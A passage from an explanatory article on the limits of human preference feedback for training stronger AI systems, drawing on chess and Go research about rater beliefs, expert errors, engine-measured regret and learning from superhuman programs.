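This is reasonable evidence that raters' beliefs about the agent affect their preferences, but the size of the effect is unclear. The gap appeared only between the two extremes, which could mean that each priming had a modest effect in its own direction, which groups of 46 would often miss, or that almost all of the effect came from one priming. The checks excluded 44% of recruits, so the people who remained were probably more attentive than a typical rater. Priming is also a weak way to instill a belief. Someone who has rated a system for weeks will have a firmer belief about it, which might affect their choices more and be harder to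 change.

The study also does not show whether unprimed raters assume a good driver, a bad one or something in between, because the control group was indistinguishable from both of the other groups. Developers who want to interpret comparisons with this model would need to find out what their own raters assume.

### Feedback relative to the agent's habits

Researchers had noticed years earlier that people adjust their feedback to the learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Some saw a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green squares, some an "alright" dog that took a roundabout route to avoid them, and some a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted path.

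Each dog repeated its usual behavior twice. On the third run, every dog took the roundabout route with the same first step, and the researchers compared the feedback on that step. The scale ran from −50 for severe punishment to 50 for the greatest reward.

| Earlier behavior | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on what the dog had done before and to punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage under the agent's current policy. In the chess example, if a player always retreats but would play perfectly after any other move, the trade has an advantage of +0.5. Once the player has learned to attack, the trade's advantage falls to −0.2.

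The middle row doesn't quite fit that account. For a dog that always takes the roundabout route, another roundabout step is neither better nor worse than usual, so its advantage is 0. People punished the step anyway, about as much as they punished the good dog for getting worse. They seem to have had the best route in mind as well as the dog's habits, which would put their baseline somewhere between the current policy and optimal play. That was easy on a small grid where the best route was obvious. A rater who can't see the best route could compare the agent only with its own habits, and would presumably stop objecting once its play was as good as the rater could recognize.

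MacGlashan and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). A person scores each action, and the algorithm makes that action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the score. If the scores equal the advantages under the current policy, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change improves. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) later proved convergence for a version that also gives credit to earlier actions.

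An older method, TAMER, assumes that the score for an action stays fixed, which causes problems when people praise less as the learner improves. In one demonstration, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach a robot to stay still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. Because this reward was weaker than the earlier burst, TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving forward, and the robot started driving. COACH avoids this problem because any reward strengthens the behavior.

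A robot learned five behaviors with COACH, each in under two minutes, but one of the researchers trained it and the comparison was informal. The more general lesson reappears in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which notes that any signal defined relative to the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

Old scores can mislead for the same reason. Suppose raters gave the trade +0.5 while the player was still retreating, then gave the attack 0 because it had become the player's normal move. A learner that pools the two scores will rank the trade above the attack. Comparing the moves side by side avoids this problem, since both share a baseline, but the comparison still depends on how the rater expects the player to continue.

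### How updated beliefs can reach the best move

A rater with low but accurate expectations of an agent can still lead it to optimal play if the rater keeps revising them. In the first round, a rater who knows how the cautious player would follow up prefers the trade to the attack. But when shown positions that follow the attack, the same rater prefers the sacrifice to the quiet move, so training teaches the player to sacrifice there. The attack is then worth 0.9, so in the second round the rater prefers it to the trade and the player learns to attack.

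This is how policy iteration works, by repeatedly evaluating the current policy and then improving it. The rater never has to compare the player with a perfect one, but does have to recognize the sacrifice when it appears and notice that the player has improved. The data also have to include positions from after the attack, even though the player avoids them. A dataset collected once, at the start, would contain only the first-round ratings, which count against attacking.

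The last condition is hard to meet when the system is much stronger than its raters. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers cannot look inside the learner and must estimate its policy by watching it. Raters can see what the system usually does, but to predict how it would handle an unfamiliar position, they would have to predict a stronger player's moves.

### Labeling segments with the policy that produced them

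Another approach is to record which policy produced each segment and to let the learner correct for that policy's weaknesses. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, define the regret of a step as

V\*(s) − Q^π(s, a)

where π is the policy that produced the segment. The earlier definition assumes optimal play after the action, while this one assumes that the same policy carries on, so an action also takes the blame for mistakes the policy would make later.

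| Action | Regret if an optimal player made it | Regret if the cautious player made it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trade | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If a rater judges the cautious player's moves in this way, they prefer the trade to the attack. A method such as contrastive preference learning treats every segment as though an optimal policy had produced it, so it infers that attacking is the worse move. With the label, the learner can instead attribute the attack's regret to the player's weak continuation.

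To make that correction, the learner must estimate how much the player's later mistakes reduce the return. Cho and colleagues prove that in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards varied choices, the difference between Q\* and Q^π equals α times the expected, discounted sum of how far π diverges from the optimal policy at each later step. The learner can therefore estimate the reduction without a reward function, by comparing π with its current approximation of the optimal policy.

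They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks with four datasets each. It had the highest success rate in 14 of the 24 cases and beat contrastive preference learning in 22. The gain was sometimes very large. On a bin-picking task with few comparisons and data from policies of mixed ability, it succeeded 84% of the time, against 18% for contrastive preference learning and 48% for a method that first learns a reward. The reward-learning method did better on all four door-opening datasets. Guessing the labels reduced performance only slightly when one kind of policy had produced all the data, but much more when the policies varied.

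A trained program supplied the preferences by estimating regret, so these experiments cannot show whether people judge a segment by the policy that produced it. The label records which agent acted, but the rater may have a different agent in mind. If a rater mistakes a superhuman player for a cautious one and rates its attack poorly, the learner uses the label to predict an excellent continuation and wrongly attributes the low rating to the attack itself. Correcting that mistake would require labeling which agent the rater had in mind, which is much harder than recording which program was running.

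Kim and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, apply this definition to language models. In their example, a rater prefers an unfinished piece of reasoning if they expect it to continue well, but the alternative if they expect it to continue badly. They also point out that automatic labels depend on an imagined continuation. A common way to score a reasoning step is to have a model finish the solution many times from that point and count the correct answers, which measures the step's value for that particular model.

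A stronger player can sometimes improve even when its moves are judged by a weaker player's prospects. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) scores reasoning steps by their advantage under a separate model, called the prover, and adds this to a score for how often the model in training reaches a correct answer. The paper proves that a weak prover can improve a stronger model if the prover's chances of success vary enough between the steps the stronger model might take. A prover that always succeeds or always fails gives every step the same score, so its scores provide no guidance. The scores also have to favor the right steps. The cautious chess player's chances differ widely between the attack (40%) and the trade (70%), but scoring by those chances puts the two moves in the wrong order.

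## How well experts and novices recognize good play

The earlier examples used an imaginary club player, but researchers have measured the errors real people make when they judge chess positions or other skilled work. Chess suits this research because an engine can supply the right answer and ratings measure players' strength. None of these studies involved training an AI system, but together they cover all four abilities a rater might have.

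### Judging who is ahead and by how much

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul ran the most direct test alongside chess tournaments in Lebanon in the summer of 2023 (*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, 2025). They showed 102 tournament players 20 positions from past games. Chess engines express an advantage as a number of extra pawns, and the players had to pick the engine's evaluation from four options, with either White or Black ahead by either 0.7 or 2.4. A lead of 0.7 means roughly a 60% chance of winning and a lead of 2.4 roughly 80%, counting a draw as half a win. Players had eight minutes for each set of ten positions and could win $10 if one answer, drawn at random, was correct.

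Players in the top half by official rating chose correctly 41.8% of the time, and those in the bottom half 31.2%. Random guessing would give 25%. An International Master (one title below grandmaster) scored 75% under similar conditions, and an unrated casual player scored 15%. These last two figures come from one person each, so they are only a rough guide to how such players perform.

The players' scores are surprisingly low. Someone who always knew which side was ahead, and tossed a coin to decide the size of the lead, would have been right half the time. The four options correspond to winning chances for White of about 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If players picked the option nearest to their own estimate, each wrong answer came from an estimate that was off by more than 0.1. The sacrifice and the solid move in the earlier example differ by 0.15, so two errors of that size in opposite directions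 would reverse their order.

This task measures whether people can estimate the size of an advantage, which a rater must do to judge how much worse a move is than the best one. Ranking two moves may be easier, because an error in judging the overall position affects both moves equally and cancels out. The players were not asked to compare moves, so their scores probably understate how well they would do it.

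Positions that were hard for the weaker half of the players also tended to be hard for the stronger half, so at least some of the difficulty was shared. Carelessness alone would have spread the mistakes evenly across positions. However, Bouacida and colleagues report how many players got each position right but not which wrong answers they chose, so the study can't show how much a majority vote would have helped.

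### How a good move hides a better one

Shared errors are much clearer in research on finding the best move. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong players a position with two forced wins. One was the smothered mate, a famous pattern in which White gives up the queen to trap Black's king behind its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves instead of five. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win.

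Everyone who missed the shorter win then saw a nearly identical position, with one bishop on a different square so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them found the three-move win. The familiar solution had kept them from using knowledge they already had. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked how many players of each strength would find the shorter one.

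| Players | Found the shorter win | Experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 100% | – |
| 6 International Masters | 50% | 86% |
| 11 masters | 18% | 74% |
| 11 candidate masters | 0% | 59% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain the failures. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically 7 to 10 seconds. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) uses eye movements to show that during such a search, the first idea keeps drawing a player's attention to whatever fits it, even while the player believes they are looking for alternatives.

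To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players only the version without the smothered mate. The experts did about as well with the distraction as players rated about 600 points lower did without it. A player rated that much lower would almost never beat them. The effect was about as large in a second experiment, where players had five minutes to find the best move in each of four more ordinary positions. Grandmasters and International Masters found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%.

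These experiments mainly measured whether players could produce the best move, and players largely made the same errors. All 11 candidate masters chose the same inferior solution, so a vote among them would have selected it unanimously. Nine of the 11 masters also chose it.

People who have seen a solution overestimate how easily others will find it. One of the experts predicted that no master would miss the shorter win, but most masters did. A developer who designs a rating task and already knows why an answer is good may likewise expect too much of the raters.

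### Recognizing a good idea once someone shows it

A rater doesn't have to find the best move, because the system may already have played it. The 12 experts evidently had no trouble accepting the shorter win once they saw it, since verifying it only requires following a few forced moves to checkmate.

Kahneman and Klein (2009) observe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the world champions Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find by themselves but could appreciate when someone led them through the idea. Similarly, few people can quickly solve a word puzzle that asks for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but almost everyone accepts "sky" as soon as they hear it. In such cases people can recognize quality they cannot produce, which is the hope behind RLHF.

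The Lebanon study tested whether players could recognize good answers when there was no quick way to check them. After evaluating ten positions, each player saw an adviser's answers to the same ten and had four minutes to revise their own. The adviser was the International Master in one round and the casual player in the other. Some players knew which adviser they had, while the rest knew only that either was equally likely. Neither adviser gave reasons.

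The table shows the effect of the master's advice. Its last row gives the score players would have reached by switching whenever the master was right and they were not.

| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Before the master's advice | 32.9% | 41.2% |
| After the master's advice | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| With perfect recognition of correct advice | about 81% | about 84% |

(The first row differs slightly from the earlier scores because it covers only the positions on which players received the master's advice.)

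Both halves gained 9.6 percentage points, a small part of the possible gain. Much of the shortfall came from players' reluctance to change their answers. Even when players knew the advice came from the master, they kept their own answer in about half the cases where they disagreed. Bouacida and colleagues suggest that people may like to stay in control of their decisions, or may become attached to an answer after working on it. A rater who sees the system's move before forming an opinion might be less attached to their own idea.

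The players who did not know their adviser provide better evidence about recognition, because stubbornness should have affected their response to good and bad advice alike. They kept their answers about 2 points less often when the advice came from the master (standard error 3.4 points), compared with about 19 points less often among players who knew the adviser's identity. People therefore responded to the adviser's reputation but showed no sign of telling good advice from bad by its content. They may still have had some ability to do so, since players who rarely change their answers have few chances to show it. But an adviser who was right 75% of the time should have been easy to tell from one who was right 15% of the time.

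People seem to recognize better work than they can produce mainly when they can check it in steps they understand. They can check a forced checkmate this way, but not a claim that White is ahead by 2.4 pawns. The club player watching the sacrifice can't check it this way either, unless the segment continues until the attack has plainly succeeded.

A third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues comes closest to the club player's mistake. They recruited 12 specialists in one opening, who all knew a standard plan and knew that it fails when a certain bishop stands on a certain square. In the test position the bishop was on that square, but a knight had also moved, and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters chose it, and none of the other seven players did. Most of the players had mentioned the plan while thinking aloud and rejected it as bad.

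Those players considered the right move but undervalued it because they relied on a rule that usually works. Twelve people and one position are limited evidence, but the players clearly shared the error, and a rater who made it would score the best move too low even after considering it.

### Ranking flawed work

Comparisons used in training often pair two imperfect answers, so it also matters whether people can rank work they could not do well themselves. To test this, Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 84 university students a 20-question English grammar test. A few weeks later, they asked 17 students from the lowest-scoring quarter and 19 from the highest to grade the tests of five classmates.

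The grades that strong students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for weak students. Weak students were also off by about 3.5 questions per test, and strong students by about 1.8. Weak students could therefore rank their classmates to some extent, much as a club player can tell a solid move from a blunder, but they were considerably worse than strong students at both ranking tests and estimating how far each fell short.

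Weak graders probably make systematic errors. A student who believes a false rule of grammar will mark a classmate's correct answer as a mistake, so the better the classmate, the more correct answers the grader will mark wrong. If a false rule is widespread, weak graders would presumably misjudge the same answers. Kruger and Dunning's results cannot show whether they did, because the study compared the accuracy of the totals, not the marks on individual questions.

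The weak students also learned little from seeing better work. They had scored at about the 10th percentile on average but guessed that they were at the 61st, and they did not lower that guess after grading their classmates' tests and looking at their own again. The strong students had assumed that others knew as much as they did, and they correctly raised their estimates of their own ranking after seeing the other tests.

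A short lesson helped much more in another study, in which 140 students tried ten logic problems and half of them then read about ten minutes of instruction on how to solve such problems. The students in the lowest quarter had solved almost none. When they reviewed their answers, those who had read the lesson correctly identified 9.3 of the ten as right or wrong on average, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. Judgment can therefore improve very quickly, provided someone knows the correct method and can teach it.

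### Raters' views of their own skill

Developers could also let raters skip comparisons they find too hard, or give more weight to confident raters. Either would help only if raters know the limits of their own skill. Kruger and Dunning argued that the least skilled people do not, because noticing mistakes in a task takes the same knowledge as doing it well.

The size of that effect is open to doubt. In their study of logical reasoning, the lowest quarter answered 9.6 of 20 questions correctly on average and guessed that they had answered 14.2, while the highest quarter answered 16.9 and guessed 14.0. Fortune (2023) pointed out that neither group was wildly wrong. The contrast is greater when students compare themselves with their classmates, partly because people tend to think they are better than average.

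Regression to the mean is also part of the explanation. When people's guesses are only weakly related to their scores, the lowest scorers will overestimate on average and the highest scorers will underestimate. In the logical reasoning study, the correlations between scores and self-assessments were between 0.05 and 0.19. If all the students had guessed 14, the averages would have looked almost the same.

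Kruger and Dunning accepted that regression makes some overestimation inevitable, but replied that it cannot explain why the short logic lesson after the test led the weakest students to lower their estimates from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0. This is good reason to think that missing knowledge plays some part, though it doesn't show how large a part. The objections also mostly don't apply to the grading experiment, which compared the grades students gave their classmates with the classmates' true scores. The main weakness of that experiment is that it had only 36 graders.

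Chess offers a better test of self-assessment, because players have public ratings based on their results. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who averaged almost 19 years of tournament experience. On average, the players put their true strength 89 points above their rating. If they were right, they would score about five points in eight games against an equally rated opponent. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60% thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

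Some of these players might have been right, since a rating can lag behind a player's improvement. But a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. The weakest players overestimated themselves most, while the top players' estimates were about right. Noise in the ratings might exaggerate this difference, but it does not easily explain why the sample was overconfident overall.

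The survey measured how well players know their own strength, not any of the four abilities, and most players erred in the same direction. Their average error of 89 points is fairly small for the purpose of choosing raters, since about 600 points separate a candidate master from an average rated player. Even self-reported skill would therefore roughly sort the strong from the weak.

But a player can know their overall strength without knowing which of their judgments to trust. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct, because it depends heavily on how consistent the available information is. The club player sees a lost piece and no compensation for it. These observations are consistent with each other, so the player would not skip the comparison or report any doubt.

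Feedback probably also affects how well people recognize good play. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked chess and poker players to predict how they would do against the other entrants. Both groups were too optimistic, but the chess players' forecasts were informed, while the poker players' were little better than random. Luck has more influence on poker results, and poker players know less about their opponents. Someone who rates AI answers and seldom learns which judgments were right may be more like the poker players.

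### What skill buys a rater

Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Klein studied how firefighters and other experts make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert but agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, as does much of nursing and firefighting. Long-range political forecasting lacks reliable cues, and Kahneman and Klein cite research in which experienced experts did no better at it than newspaper readers.

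Skill acquired under these conditions helps raters a good deal. Stronger players judged positions more accurately, and strong students ranked their classmates' work better. Most importantly, greater skill can remove mistakes that would remain after adding more raters of the same skill. In the smothered mate position, where one grandmaster would have been more useful than any number of candidate masters, an extra 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the shorter win by about 3.7.

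But that advantage depended on the difficulty of the problem. In the four more ordinary positions, an extra 100 points multiplied the odds by only about 1.8. The second experiment also included an easier position, where every expert found the best move but a familiar alternative still misled some average players. In the opening specialists' position, even a grandmaster went wrong. At each level, whether players resisted the familiar idea depended on whether they were strong enough to find the better one. This pattern probably continues beyond the top of the human range, although these experiments did not test that.

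The conditions for trustworthy intuition also may not hold when people judge an engine's moves, because players develop their intuition mostly from games between people. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if the attacker finds a long series of moves that no person would find. It will nearly always lose in human games, so players will correctly learn that people should not play it. When an engine makes the same sacrifice, that experience would incline them to reject a winning move. A grandmaster has more of this experience than a club player, so greater skill could make the error more consistent. This is the mistaken belief about the agent described in the previous section, here acquired through years of accurate feedback about human players.

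Experts judging play within the human range also have help that may not be available for play above it. Someone stronger can teach the correct method, lead a weaker player through an idea, or show which raters deserve more weight. The researchers relied on similar help, since each experiment needed a forced checkmate, an engine evaluation or an answer key to determine who was right. Chess players can now get some of this help from engines and learn afterwards that a strange move was sound, but a person judging a new research plan usually has no comparable source of answers.

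## What chess and Go engines reveal about human judgments

Engines let researchers estimate the regret of each move in a game. An engine scores the position after every legal move, and the best move's score minus the played move's score is an estimate of the regret, V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a). Researchers can do this for millions of recorded moves, far more than any laboratory study could collect.

Chess engines usually give scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, count a loss of more than 50 centipawns as an inaccuracy, more than 100 as a mistake and 200 or more as a blunder. But they warn that these numbers depend heavily on context, because the reward in chess comes from the result and not from the pawns. Lichess, a free chess website, therefore converts centipawns into winning chances. A post on its forum, *Which centipawn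 calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes the formula, which simplifies to

win chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

Suppose a player gives up 200 centipawns in a level position and another player does the same in a won one.

| Position | Best move | Move played | Loss in centipawns | Loss in winning chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | +20 (51.8%) | −180 (34.0%) | 200 | 17.8 points |
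| Won | +900 (96.5%) | +700 (92.9%) | 200 | 3.6 points |

The formula is the same logistic curve that preference models use, so a loss of 200 centipawns always divides the odds of winning by about 2.1. In the level position, the odds fall from slightly better than even to about 1 to 2. In the won position, they fall from about 27 to 1 to about 13 to 1, and the player still almost always wins. If only winning is rewarded, the first mistake has five times the regret of the second, although a rater who counts pawns would call them equally bad.

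The conversion varies. According to the same post, Stockfish's documentation equates a one-pawn lead with a 50% chance of winning and almost a 50% chance of drawing. If a draw counts as half a win, that is an expected score of about 75%, compared with 59% from the Lichess formula. Any such curve depends on whose games it is based on, because a lead is worth more to players who rarely squander it. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* estimates what a lead is worth to grandmasters by starting with about 4,500 games and keeping only those between closely matched players, at least one of them rated above 2500.

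### Three yardsticks

An engine's score is only an estimate, so regret calculated from it is the perceived regret of an extremely strong rater. Even such a rater can be far weaker than another program, as happened in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and try to surround the most territory. In 2017 a version of the program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0. Gobet and Sala (2019) note in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* that a newer version, AlphaGo Zero, beat that program 89–11 a few months later. That score implies a gap of about 360 Elo points between two programs that were both stronger than any human.

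A tablebase avoids this problem because it is exact. Programs build one by starting from finished chess positions and working backwards, until they have the result under perfect play of every position with a given number of pieces. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the regret of any move is exactly 0, ½ or 1. But a tablebase covers only positions with very few pieces, and one for seven pieces takes up more than a hundred terabytes.

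Human opinion is available for every position, and outside games it is often the only yardstick, but its reliability is in question here. Checking one person's judgment against another's can mislead even when both are experts. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared more than 100,000 professional chess moves with the choices of an engine restricted to roughly human strength, then scored both with a much stronger engine. When the professionals departed from the restricted engine's choice, their play was not necessarily worse, and in bad positions it tended to be better. Anyone judging the moves by the restricted engine alone would have counted some good decisions as errors. A developer who checks raters against other raters of the same skill runs the same risk.

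### Human errors against perfect play

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a six-piece tablebase to avoid mixing people's mistakes with an engine's. An engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result, so it is hard to call the lower-scoring move an error. They defined a blunder as a move that worsens the result under perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw. Their data came from about 200 million online games between amateurs and a million tournament games between strong players. These contained 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 tournament decisions in positions that had at most six pieces and were not already lost.

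They measured the difficulty of a position by the share of its legal moves that are blunders, which they call its blunder potential, β. A simple formula fits the error rates well. If a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder, then

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was a c of about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. This works like the noisy-rational model with only two values, one for every sound move and one for every blunder. The formula gives these rates:

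| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Stronger players blundered less at every level of difficulty, but difficulty mattered more than skill. Among amateurs, a 0.2 rise in blunder potential had a larger effect than a 600-point difference in rating. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict blunders in a sample where half the moves were blunders. It was right 75% of the time when given only the difficulty of the position, 55% when given only the players' ratings and 53% when given only the time left on the clock.

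A rater's accuracy will therefore depend heavily on which test cases the developer chooses. A weak rater tested on easy cases can look better than a strong one tested on hard cases. Skill matters more when the position is held constant. For 25 very common positions, a player's rating alone predicted blunders 62% of the time.

Anderson and colleagues found a few common positions, which they call skill-anomalous, where stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples they give, the player had a forced win and could at worst draw, so there was no good reason to give up the win. They do not explain the pattern. Stronger players might be applying a rule that usually works, as the opening specialists did when they rejected a plan that was sound in that one position. Whatever the cause, the strongest rater will not always give the best judgment.

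Extra time helped less than one might expect. Most of these games allowed each player three minutes in total, and blunder rates were nearly flat once a player had more than about ten seconds left. Players who spent longer on a move were more likely to get it wrong, even in the same position. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, found the same in slow professional games. Across some 80,000 moves, each extra minute was associated with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of playing the engine's best move, or 1.6 points after they accounted for difficulty and time pressure. People think longer when they are unsure, so a long pause is more often a sign of trouble than of care, and these results don't mean that thinking does harm. A developer who trusted slow answers more than quick ones would probably be wrong to do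 so.

Anderson and colleagues also tested whether people can tell where others go wrong. They showed visitors to chess forums pairs of positions, along with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which of the two White had blundered. The 720 participants were right 69% of the time. The prediction program was right 79% of the time, and nearly all of its success came from the blunder potential. It calculated this by using a tablebase to count the bad moves in each position, which no person could match by eye.

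These results cover only chess endgames, and most of the amateur decisions came from very fast games. The measure is also coarse, since it counts a slip from a win to a draw the same as a slip from a win to a loss and cannot rank two moves that lead to the same result.

### Move 37

No tablebase exists for a full game of Go, so for most of the game's history the best standard for judging play was the opinion of the strongest players. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Its 37th move in the second game has become the standard example of a move beyond human understanding. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as exceptionally strong and notes that it surprised both the commentators and Lee. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural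 transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human player making the move at about 1 in 10,000.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) quotes Lee's remarks in the *New York Times* that month about AlphaGo's play in general. Lee had begun to wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones, and said the program's style took time to get used to. Ke Jie went further after losing in 2017, saying that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go.

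Move 37 shows why the source of the training signal matters. AlphaGo improved largely by playing against itself and learning from who won, so it could learn the move without anyone approving of it. If its training had depended on professionals' preferences between moves, their surprise suggests that move 37 would at least have been harder to learn. However, they could have been surprised by the move without disapproving of it. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is about producing the move, and is little evidence of whether professionals would have recognized its quality when asked to compare it with a more natural one.

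### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

In a much broader study, Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For each one, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the win rate after that move and after the human's. The difference in percentage points is the engine-measured regret, and the human move's quality score is 100 minus that regret. If KataGo's move gives a win rate of 52% and the human's gives 49%, the human move scores 97.

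For 66 years, the quality of professional play in this part of the game barely changed. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. We would expect such a long plateau if professionals shared the same errors, because when both players undervalue the same kind of move, neither exploits the other's mistake.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their database. Before superhuman AI, these novel moves gave up 0.61 percentage points more than other moves. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09 points, because novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60. Players also began leaving known sequences earlier in the game.

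Each side plays 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.60 percentage points per move adds up to roughly 18 points over the opening if the opponent has not improved as well. Still, about 40% of all the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, so Ke Jie's verdict looks too harsh.

Players might simply have memorized the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

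- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games have left all known sequences, and found improvement there too.
- They checked replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorized sequence would no longer help. These had also become better.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if someone had played them before 2016. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

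Memorization therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and professionals seem to have learned to judge unfamiliar positions better. However, this is only a before-and-after comparison, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. Bilalić and colleagues describe another study with stronger evidence that access to the programs mattered. Go players serving in the Korean army, who could not use an open-source program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

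Measured improvement in human play is also hard to interpret because players learned from the same kind of program that scores their moves. Brinkmann and colleagues report that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since such a program became public in 2017. KataGo cannot detect errors it shares with the players it scores, so a player who copies its mistakes will still score well. The improvement is probably mostly real, though, because the programs are much stronger than human players.

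Chess shows no jump comparable to the one in Go. Bilalić and colleagues analyzed 11.6 million decisions from the games of leading players between 1985 and 2021. Decision quality mostly rose steadily, apart from marked gains among the best juniors in the late 1990s. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no clear effect on the very best players, probably because chess engines had caught up with the best humans by the mid-2000s and strong players had already spent years learning from them. In Go, superhuman programs arrived almost at once. The quality of the top chess players' decisions did correlate with the strength of the best available engine, at 0.75 on one measure, but two things that rise over 40 years will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

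### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Professional Go players learned from programs over several years and in their own ways. Schut and colleagues ran a very small, controlled version of this process with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human games. They wanted to find ideas that the program uses and people don't, and test whether top players could learn them.

They began by comparing the continuation AlphaZero chose in a position with inferior ones it had considered. For each comparison, they looked for a pattern in the activity of its neural network that was stronger along the chosen line. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept, which then had to pass two tests. First, it had to be teachable, meaning that examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right move in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. It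 also had to be novel, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles. Next, they studied the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

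| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows what these players had been missing. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. White stands better after the sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square. The detour looks pointless at first, and a rater who saw a segment that ended when the bishop retreated would have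 very little evidence of its value.

The experiment supports the idea that people can learn to appreciate moves they would not have played. The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", though one found a move "not natural". Their praise is weaker evidence than their scores, because they saw AlphaZero's full continuations and presumably respected the source. Similarly, the Lebanese tournament players followed a strong adviser mainly when they knew who it was.

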